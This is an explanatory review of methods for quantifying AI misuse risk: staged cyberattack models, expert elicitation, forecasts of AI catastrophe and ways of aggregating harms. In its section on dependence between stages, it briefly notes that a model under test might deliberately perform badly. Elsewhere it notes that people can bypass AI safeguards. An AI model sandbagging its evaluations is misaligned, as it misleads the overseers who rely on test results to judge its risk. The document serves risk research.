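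The dependencies between factors, shown by the arrows, can change the estimate of expected damage. Suppose there is a 60% chance that attackers have an AI good enough to produce the "with AI" column of the example, and a 40% chance that their AI does not help them. The expected damage is 0.6 × $13.5 million + 0.4 × $4 million, or $9.7 million. An analyst who averaged each factor separately and then multiplied the averages would get only $8.7 million, because this method ignores the fact that the high values occur together.

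### Ranges instead of single values

The experts give a best guess and a range for each factor. Suppose that each range in the first four rows of the table below has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and that each best guess is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given multiple.

| Factor, with AI | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 120 | 60 to 240 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 15 | 7.5 to 30 |
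| Probability of success | 3% | 1% to 9% |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $50,000 to $1.25 million |
| Expected damage per year | $13.5 million | $1.5 million to $120 million |

The last row comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each of the four factors, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. In about 16% of the draws, the expected damage exceeds $50 million a year. The average over all draws is about $33 million, well above the $13.5 million obtained from the best guesses, because a few draws with several high values raise it.

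In the simulation, uncertainty about the damage per success widens the range most. If the analyst knew that damage exactly, the range would shrink to about $3 million to $59 million. Knowing any other factor exactly would narrow it less, so better data on victims' losses would be the most useful data to collect.

These figures assume that the errors in the four factors are unrelated. If the errors always went in the same direction, the range would be $225,000 to $810 million. An expert who overestimates one effect of AI may well overestimate the others, so Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert.

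The 16% is the chance, given the experts' uncertainty, that the long-run average damage is more than $50 million a year, not the chance that damage in any single year is that high. Rare disasters are also hard to estimate. If one successful attack in 1,000 costs $200 million instead of $250,000, the average damage per success rises to about $450,000, and experts who have a typical attack in mind will probably miss this. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method is likely to underestimate such risks, and recommend modelling them separately.

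### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios. They compared the baseline with a world in which attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025. The top scores they used for that month were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

| Attackers | Attack | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Deceptive emails and invoice fraud | Rose most |
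| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Rose |
| One to three criminals | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Rose |
| Criminal group | Knocking online services offline | Rose |
| Criminal group | Ransomware against small firms | Rose |
| Criminal group | Ransomware against large firms | Fell |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a smaller power company | Rose |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a major power company | Rose |
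| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against an arms manufacturer | Fell |

The estimates were much higher again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The October 2025 scores are now more than a year old, so a current estimate would need newer ones.

The size of the increases depends heavily on who made the estimates. A language model playing the part of five experts estimated the uplift for every scenario, while human experts did so only for ransomware against small firms. For that scenario, the humans expected a far larger increase in risk than the model did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to work on first.

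Even the direction of some estimated changes in risk is doubtful. In the two scenarios where risk fell, the language model's explanation was that current AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from the width and symmetry of the uncertainty ranges. Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a best guess of $200,000 and a 90% range from $40,000 to $1 million, which gives an average of about $320,000. If the language model's estimate with AI is $220,000, give or take $20,000, the average falls by almost a third although the best guess has risen. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in the language model's answers, which often had narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. These two results therefore don't show that AI makes espionage or attacks on large firms less dangerous.

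The rise for deceptive emails is easier to believe, because AI models can clearly write personalised messages and research their recipients. But neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the key risk indicator for the scenario with the largest increase has little to do with the main skill involved.

The models also show different ways AI could raise risk. In the data theft and extortion model, AI considerably increased the number of attacks but did not improve their chance of success. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. According to the language model's explanations, attackers who try more often are more likely to attract the police, and they may lack the infrastructure for more attempts.

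Murray and colleagues paired small and large targets to see whether AI lets attackers move to larger ones. For ransomware, they found no clear sign of this. For power companies, the number of groups attacking large targets grew faster than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks on large targets grew less.

### Other kinds of misuse

Murray and colleagues expect the method to work for weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but in their 2025 papers they tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They do not claim it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, which have no attacker and no clear sequence of stages.

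Cybersecurity was also an unusually easy place to start because it has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, which the nine models use to define their stages. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Analysts also cannot estimate a baseline for loss of control in the usual way, because it cannot happen without AI.

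Murray and colleagues describe an analysis of biological risk by Luca Righetti (2025). It starts from a hypothetical result in which the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points with AI. Righetti then estimates how much this would increase the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The calculation has the same structure as the cyber models, but analysts have far fewer past attacks to estimate the baseline from.

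### Searching for hazards and using wide bands

Murray and colleagues start from known types of attack, whereas *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system and looks for ways it could cause harm. The search has four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect.

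Under each heading, assessors take one feature at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask which new harms become possible. For example, if a chatbot that answers questions about medicines were also allowed to send orders to a pharmacy, an error about a dose could lead the pharmacy to dispense the wrong amount. Assessors also consider combinations of features, and distinguish harm caused by a system's mistakes from harm caused by a system that does something dangerous well.

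They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in bands that typically span a factor of ten. According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula for likelihood has three parts:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If an assessor puts these at 90%, 10% and 2%, their product is 0.18%, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the last two figures could each be three times too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from 0.02% to 1.6%, a range that covers parts of three bands. Wisakanto and colleagues think wide bands are the right choice when data are so scarce, and this example supports that view.

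However, bands hide important changes. Annual damage could rise from $11 million to $90 million and stay in the same band. A company that wants to know whether its new model is three times as dangerous as the old one needs a finer measure.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The two methods fit together fairly well, because an assessor could use the broad search to find scenarios that past attacks would not suggest, and then model the most serious ones in stages.

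### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decision that a risk estimate has to inform. Many AI companies have said that they will add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, but they often define the threshold in words such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers. Most of these thresholds are also yes-or-no tests of capability, so two models with nearly the same risk can be classed differently, one as safe and the other as dangerous. The company Magic has one of the more precise thresholds, which includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding certain vulnerabilities, but even this concerns what attackers can do rather than how much harm to expect.

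Jackson and colleagues propose turning each part of such a threshold into a node in a Bayesian network, with nodes for attackers, AI capabilities, defences and safeguards. The network would estimate how likely the harm is to exceed a chosen level. The researchers illustrate the approach with deceptive emails but do not propose a definitive threshold.

With this approach, analysts can combine expert opinion with data as the data arrive. They treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a set of past cases, and use more cases when the expert is more confident. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 3%, and the analyst gives this the same weight as 100 observed attempts, of which 3 succeeded. If investigators later record 300 real attempts with 5 successes, the new estimate is 8 in 400, or 2%.

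A full network also lets analysts reason backwards. If fraud losses suddenly jump, analysts can raise the probability that criminals have obtained a more capable AI. The network in the nine cyber models works only forwards, from test scores to damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot, for example, calculate the chance of success at one stage given success at another.

These networks need many more inputs than staged models. A yes-or-no node with two yes-or-no influences needs four probabilities, one for each combination, and a node with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues therefore expect researchers to begin with small networks that answer narrow questions. The networks might eventually be better for deciding when to act, but the staged models are further along because they already produce estimates that other experts can dispute.

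### Failures that nobody listed

Bayesian networks can include a leak term, which is the chance of success by a route that is not in the model. In the earlier example, two ways into a network gave a 28% chance of getting in. A 5% leak term would raise this to about 32%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out some routes, but for simplicity they set every leak term to zero.

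A model can also omit whole scenarios. At a workshop Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can help a defender choose between two protective measures, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

Murray and colleagues reply that their estimates cover only the year ahead, and that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that period. This argument is reasonable for everyday cybercrime, most of which repeats methods that already work. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because a single new kind of attack could do more damage than a year of ordinary ones.

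Past experience also provides little reassurance. If three years have passed without a catastrophic attack of a new kind, the 3/*n* rule puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of such attacks at about one a year. The frequency assigned to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category would therefore have to be very high or rest on judgment.

A more systematic search can find some of the missing scenarios. But Wisakanto and colleagues accept that it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, and recommend leaving a margin for unforeseen risks.

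### Dependence between stages

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the wrong result if the analyst uses average success rates instead of conditional ones. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of four stages 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at every stage is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives a 6% chance of completing all four. The true figure is 33%, because almost everyone who gets past the first stage is skilled.

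AI capabilities are related in the same way, since a model that is good at one stage of an attack is usually good at others. Analysts could in principle estimate all of these relationships, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues note that 5 factors have 10 pairs and 10 factors have 45. The extra estimates may add more uncertainty than they remove.

Murray and colleagues reply that their experts estimate each stage on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and that linking the factors to test scores accounts for some of the rest. This should deal with most of the problem in the example, if the experts actually consider the attackers who are left at each stage. The models still omit some effects, such as the additional attackers that a higher success rate would probably attract.

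A more serious common cause is the test itself. If evaluators fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, or the model deliberately performs badly, the estimated risk will be too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if they included it.

### Defenders who adapt

Attackers and defenders change their behaviour in response to being studied, unlike the pumps in a reactor. If defenders in the invented example responded halfway through the year and brought the success rate back down from 3% to 2%, the year's damage would be about $11 million instead of $13.5 million. Attackers might then switch to a method covered by a different scenario, or by none of them.

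Murray and colleagues left new defences out of the nine models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They say analysts could add defences later, and the models will need constant updating in any case. Frequent updating is probably more practical than trying to predict every move and response, but workshop participants doubted that the few people who build risk models and test AI systems could keep up.

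The models also assume that attackers can use an AI's full capabilities despite its safeguards. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that people can still bypass the safeguards of even the most advanced AI models, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. If safeguards stopped the AI from helping in 60% of cases, the added damage in the example would fall from $9.5 million to $3.8 million, and the total would be $7.8 million.

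These omissions make it uncertain whether the results are a lower bound. Missing scenarios make the total too low, but ignoring defences and safeguards can make the estimate for a particular scenario too high. The total could therefore be above or below the true risk, depending on which error is larger.

### The disappearing baseline

The nine risk models take their baseline from data covering roughly the two or three years before the report. Murray and colleagues argue that attackers were not yet using AI widely in that period, and that the AI models then available could give them little help. In May 2024, for example, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench.

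That argument gets weaker every year. Newer data will include attacks in which AI helped, often without anyone recording it, while data from before 2024 will cover old software, defences and criminal groups. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the only way to measure uplift may eventually be to recruit people and have some work without AI. Even then, people who have relied on AI for years may do worse without it than their predecessors did, which would make the uplift look larger.

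A developer could instead compare each new model with the previous one. This is easier to measure, but Jackson and colleagues warn that it can make a growing danger look normal. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 20%, no single release looks alarming, but the final risk is more than six times the starting risk. For some decisions, an estimate of total expected damage may therefore be more useful than an estimate of uplift, and it does not require knowing what would have happened without AI.

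## Using expert judgement and forecasts where data are missing

A model of an attack needs numbers that nobody has measured, such as the probability that a criminal group using a given AI system breaks into a small firm's network. Analysts have to ask experts for estimates, but the answers can depend on how the analysts phrase the question and which expert speaks first. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates while reducing these influences.

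### The IDEA protocol, step by step

For their cyber models, Murray and colleagues used a procedure called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It grew out of the Australian government's need for better estimates of biosecurity risks. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017) recommend recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds and taking them through these steps:

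1. Each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how confident they are that the truth lies in that range.
2. The analyst converts all the ranges to the same confidence level, usually 80% or 90%, and shows everyone the results under code names.
3. The experts discuss why their answers differ. They try to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and do not have to reach a consensus.
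4. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
5. The analyst combines the second set mathematically.

Under the protocol, the analyst asks for the extremes before the best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Experts are also less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when the analyst asks for a fixed one, such as an 80% range. For the probability of a single event, the analyst drops the confidence question, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

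One group used the protocol to estimate the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. All but one of the experts put it at 0.5 or less, but one very high answer pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts, including the one who gave that answer, changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The median of the first estimates would have been 0.5 or less, but it would not have shown whether the outlying expert had misread the question or knew something the others did not.

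### Combining three experts' answers

Suppose three experts estimate how many criminal groups would try a certain attack next year if they all had a particular AI model. Expert B's best guess is 120, and B is 60% confident that the number lies between 90 and 165. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives 80 to 180.

| Expert | Best guess | 80% range |
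|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 to 125 |
| B | 120 | 80 to 180 |
| C | 500 | 250 to 1,000 |

The analyst can combine these in several ways.

| Method | Central estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the answers | 240 | 137 to 435 |
| Median of the answers | 120 | 80 to 180 |
| Mixture of the distributions | 128 | 84 to 664 |

The mean is a compromise that none of the experts would accept, and its range excludes all three best guesses. The median does not depend on how far C is from the others, and would be the same if C had said 5,000. For the mixture, the analyst fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, then thousands of times picks an expert at random and draws a value from that expert's distribution. The mixture gives only about a 6% chance that the number is between 200 and 300, where the mean lies. Its wide range reflects the experts' disagreement.

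Hemming and colleagues recommend the mean as a simple default, but acknowledge that in two large comparisons it did worse than combining fitted distributions. Murray and colleagues used a mixture, which requires an assumption about what a "best guess" is. The protocol doesn't define it, and they treated it as the most likely value. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a distribution with this average:

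average = (lowest possible + 4 × most likely + highest possible) / 6

If the limits are 50 and 1,000 and the most likely value is 100, the average is about 240. An expert who meant 100 as the average would be surprised by this result.

### Nine experts and 50 estimates each

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated the ten factors in a model of ransomware attacks on small firms at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 estimates. They did this before and after an online discussion led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Because such a study takes weeks or months, the human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios.

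The researchers checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they correlated the width of the ranges with the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. The expert at 0.8 mostly gave wide ranges for unusual answers, while the expert at 0.08 was about as certain whether or not they agreed with the group. A mixture uses both experts' ranges as given, without adjusting for this difference.

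Some answers were also odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

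### Language models as estimators

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, stood in for five experts across all nine scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

Gaps between a language model's estimates and human estimates compound when the risk model multiplies its factors. If the language model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human figures, its estimate of total damage would be an eighth of the human estimate.

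The five simulated experts also disagreed less than the real ones did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, since all five were the same model with different instructions. The model sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions said this AI could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack. Human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising estimates.

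### Why agreement is not accuracy

Nobody knows the true values in the ransomware scenario, so the comparison shows only how closely the language model's estimates match those of nine experts. If the experts overestimate how much AI helps criminals, model estimates that match theirs will also be too high. The model was also trained on many of the same reports and news articles that the experts have read, so its estimates may contain the same errors.

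Averaging removes only the errors that experts do not share. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *ρ*, the average of *n* experts has an error of

√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

Averaging the estimates of nine experts whose errors are independent reduces the typical error to 0.33 times that of a single expert. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of nine estimates still has 0.75 times the error of a single expert, and the average of 100 has 0.71 times.

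To measure accuracy, researchers have to ask questions whose answers they will learn later. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people 14 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. People are well calibrated if their 80% ranges contain the true value 80% of the time. In the first round, the participants' ranges contained it 69% of the time, so they were somewhat overconfident. Averaging their answers in groups improved the best guesses, but the averaged ranges still contained the true value 69% of the time.

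Of the 44 people who changed a best guess after discussion, 36 became more accurate. In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. But neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not people whom colleagues had recommended. An impressive list of experts is therefore weak evidence that an AI risk estimate is right. Accuracy on test questions with known answers would be better evidence, and analysts could include a few such questions in every elicitation.

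### Decomposed or direct questions

Murray and colleagues asked about small parts of an attack and calculated the total. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* instead asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the outcome itself. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

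Decomposed questions are easier to reason about because they leave less room for interpretation. If an analyst asks nine people for the annual damage from AI-assisted ransomware, they may imagine nine different kinds of attack, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. When people estimate each stage separately, a critic can dispute the success rate at one stage without rejecting the whole estimate. The reef researchers also cite some evidence that people's estimates improve when they build an explicit model.

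On the other hand, experts who answer a direct question can allow for things that the cyber models leave out, such as new defences and the extra criminals that a profitable attack would attract. They can also use everything they know about an AI system, while the cyber study gave its experts little more than the hardest test task the system could solve. Agreement on the narrow questions can also be misleading, because experts who agree about every stage may still disagree about how the stages combine, and therefore about the total. In that case, the analyst has decided for them how the stages combine.

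When experts break a quantity into parts and multiply their estimates of each part, the errors also multiply. If each of four estimates is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of four. Decomposition improves accuracy only if experts' direct guesses would be off by more than that.

Experts in the cyber study answered only decomposed questions, so the study cannot show whether these produce more accurate estimates than direct questions. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning experts to one kind of question or the other and comparing their estimates with an outcome that will be known within a year, such as reported ransomware losses. Until someone does this, it makes sense to ask both kinds. If the total calculated from the decomposed answers is $33 million and the same experts' direct estimate is $300 million, the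 analyst should look for whatever the model has left out.

### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Researchers mostly forecast the largest risks by asking directly how likely they are. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In September 2026 it also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports forecasts from both, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* adds the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

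| Probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The panel answered in May and June 2026. For the panel, a catastrophe meant that AI causes more than one in ten of the world's people to die within five years. AIRO uses a similar definition, an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population with AI as the immediate cause. Ten percent of the world's population is roughly 800 million people, so an attack that killed 10 million would not count.

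AIRO reports the median forecast of the four AI models that score highest on an index of general capability, allowing one from each model family. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Each model's forecast for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high when it was conditional on faster AI progress over the next six months than the model had predicted.

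An automated panel can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue and update its answers whenever the news changes. The institute also reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. However, that test can score only questions whose answers are already known. The panel's four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share more errors than four human experts would.

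AIRO's probability for 2050 is three times the median expert's, but the language model in the cyber study gave lower estimates than the humans. Analysts therefore can't correct for bias in language models by always adjusting their estimates in the same direction.

### The MIT study of 24 risks

A much larger group of experts gave far higher estimates. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies take no additional measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

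*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. In three rounds between September and November 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels for each risk they knew about. They could revise their answers after seeing other people's ratings and reasons. The experts gave the highest chances of catastrophe to dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and to weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%).

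Much of the difference between these figures and the panel's 0.3% comes from the definition of "catastrophic". In the MIT study, an outcome was catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the worldwide collapse of democracy, so a financial loss could qualify even if nobody died. The scale also had a gap between categories, since a loss of $50 billion was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

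The definition probably does not explain the whole gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered smaller events, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, with about a quarter of that chance, or roughly 15%, falling by 2031. The MIT experts gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. They could count gradual and intangible harms, but they may also have been more worried to begin with, since some had nominated themselves and everyone rated only risks in their own areas of expertise.

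The MIT figures are also means, while the panel's are medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is 6.9%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, where a few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. They describe the results as a summary of expert beliefs and caution that the probabilities may not be well calibrated.

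The ranking may be more useful than the probabilities, but it also depends on what the experts are asked. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th out of 24 risks for severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

### Checking forecasters on short-term questions

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve within a few years. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted the answers to 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how accurate they were on the first 38 questions to resolve.

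Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. As in the reef study, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

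The participants' short-term accuracy did not help to settle the long-term questions, because those who were more accurate were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest. Individuals also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, but such a rule would give no warning of a catastrophe.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic about AI than superforecasters in the same tournament, and that neither group had changed its forecasts much after four months of debate. Discussion can correct a misread question, but these groups disagreed about how the world works.

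When events are rare, outcomes also provide very little information about which forecaster is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3% and another puts it at 3%. If none occurs, the first had given that result a probability of 99.7% and the second 97%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.03, although their estimates of the risk differ tenfold. Researchers would need about 100 independent questions of the same kind to tell the two apart with any confidence. If the 3% forecaster were right about all of them, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events occurred.

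Researchers can at least test forecasters on events that resemble the harm more closely than a mathematics contest does. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. For 2026, the institute's median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such losses probably understands how criminals use AI, which is relevant to the risk of a large cyberattack. But this accuracy is much weaker evidence that the forecaster can predict a kind of attack that has never happened.

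## Adding up harms across people, scenarios and kinds

The methods described so far estimate one harm in one group of people or one scenario. Someone deciding about a whole product usually wants a total, which may mean adding cases across a population, losses across scenarios, or harms as different as deaths and stolen money.

### The share of cases due to an exposure

Suppose 4% of a country's teenagers use companion chatbots heavily, and heavy use multiplies their risk of depression by 1.5. The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. If *p* is the share of people exposed and *RR* is the relative risk (the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it), the fraction is

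*p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)) = 0.02 / 1.02, or about 2%

Counting cases gives the same answer. In a hypothetical group of a million teenagers, the 960,000 who are not heavy users have a yearly risk of 5%, which gives 48,000 cases. The 40,000 heavy users have a risk of 7.5%, which gives 3,000 cases, 1,000 more than they would have had at 5% without heavy use. Those 1,000 are about 2% of all 51,000 cases.

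The relative risk has to measure a causal effect. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* points out that if it measures only an association, the formula could attribute heart disease to visits to the doctor.

Even a correct causal relative risk can give the wrong fraction if heavy users were already more likely to become depressed. Suppose 10% of them would have become depressed without the chatbot, and 15% do with it. The chatbot then causes 2,000 of their 6,000 cases. The country has 54,000 cases in total, so the true fraction is 3.7%. Simply comparing heavy users with everyone else would give a relative risk of 3, and the formula would turn that into 7.4%. Adjusting properly for the earlier difference would give the correct causal relative risk of 1.5, but the formula would then give 2%.

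*Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) examines this bias in the standard formula. An alternative, Miettinen's formula, uses the exposed share of cases instead of the exposed share of the population. Here, 6,000 of the 54,000 cases were exposed, and multiplying that share by (1.5 − 1)/1.5 gives the correct 3.7%.

The fractions of cases attributed to different causes can't be added up. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that they usually come to more than 100%, because one case can have several causes and removing any of them would have prevented it. If a teenager would not have become depressed without both a chatbot and bullying, the case counts in full towards both fractions. Widening the definition of exposure also tends to raise the fraction. In Levine's extreme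 example, being older than 15 would account for 100% of breast cancer. A claim that chatbots cause 10% of depression might therefore depend on counting everyone who has ever opened one as exposed.

Levine mainly argues that the fraction shows how many cases a policy would prevent only if some intervention could remove the extra risk and change nothing else. An age limit might send teenagers to social media or to chatbots with weaker safeguards. Making a chatbot less flattering might reduce the risk without reducing use. Neither policy would necessarily prevent exactly 1,000 cases.

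The fraction is also a poor way to rank harms, because it is relative to the number of cases of each disorder. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns against using such figures to rank preventable causes. Two percent of the depression in this example is 1,000 cases, whereas half the cases of a disorder that affects 100 teenagers in a million is 50.

### Harm concentrated in a few people

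A relative risk of 1.5 is an average over all heavy users. If only one heavy user in ten is susceptible, all 1,000 extra cases occur among 4,000 people, whose risk rises from 5% to 30%, while the other 36,000 are unaffected. The population attributable fraction is still 2%.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* shows how an average can hide high-risk conversations in real data. An AI judge scored the safety of replies in 15,555 health conversations from 1 to 7, and each conversation took the score of its lowest-scoring reply. The median was 6 in all four countries, but between 20.6% and 26.3% of conversations scored 3 or below, which the researchers counted as high-risk. In every country, most users had at least one high-risk conversation.

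The judge then rescored the replies using a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations it had first rated safe were now rated unsafe for that user. Fitness advice went from one of the safest kinds to one of the riskiest, since fasting or heavy lifting can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder or a history of surgery. Although these are an AI model's ratings of risk rather than injuries, they are a good reason to report the risk for susceptible groups beside the population total.

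### Scenarios that overlap

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the damage in one ransomware scenario at about $102 million a year by multiplying 10 criminal groups by 200 attacks each, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. To check these inputs, the researchers extrapolated to all such criminals, which implied about $600 million a year in ransom payments worldwide. That is reasonably close to the $813 million that the data company Chainalysis reported for 2024.

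Adding the losses from several scenarios can count the same damage twice. Suppose analysts use one model to estimate that stolen logins cause $50 million in damage a year, including attacks by criminals who buy the logins, and another to estimate that ransomware causes $100 million. If both estimates include the same $30 million in damage from ransomware attacks that began with stolen logins, the total is $120 million, not $150 million.

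*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion a year to global losses from cyberattacks. This figure is the sum of the losses from ten types of attack, which the paper treats as separate even though it acknowledges that stolen logins can lead to ransomware.

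The inputs are mostly Anterola and colleagues' own assumptions. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and chose values for the ten types that add up to it. The 90% interval for that estimate runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their result scales with the estimate, so this uncertainty alone gives the result a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. They call the calculation a first pass and put more weight on its structure than on the dollar value.

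Anterola and colleagues also compare the total with the $1 billion of damage that counts as catastrophic under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. But the law's threshold applies to a single incident, while their total covers a whole year and comes mostly from small crimes. They acknowledge that the yearly total could be 68 times the threshold without any incident reaching it.

### Shared causes

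Overlap makes a total too high. A shared cause leaves the expected total unchanged but makes a very bad year much more likely. For example, Parikh and colleagues point out that a single model update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI model to answer customers, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of the model's errors. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that they exceed $20 million in a year is less than 1 in 500. If they all come from one faulty update, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance that every company loses, for a total of $1 billion.

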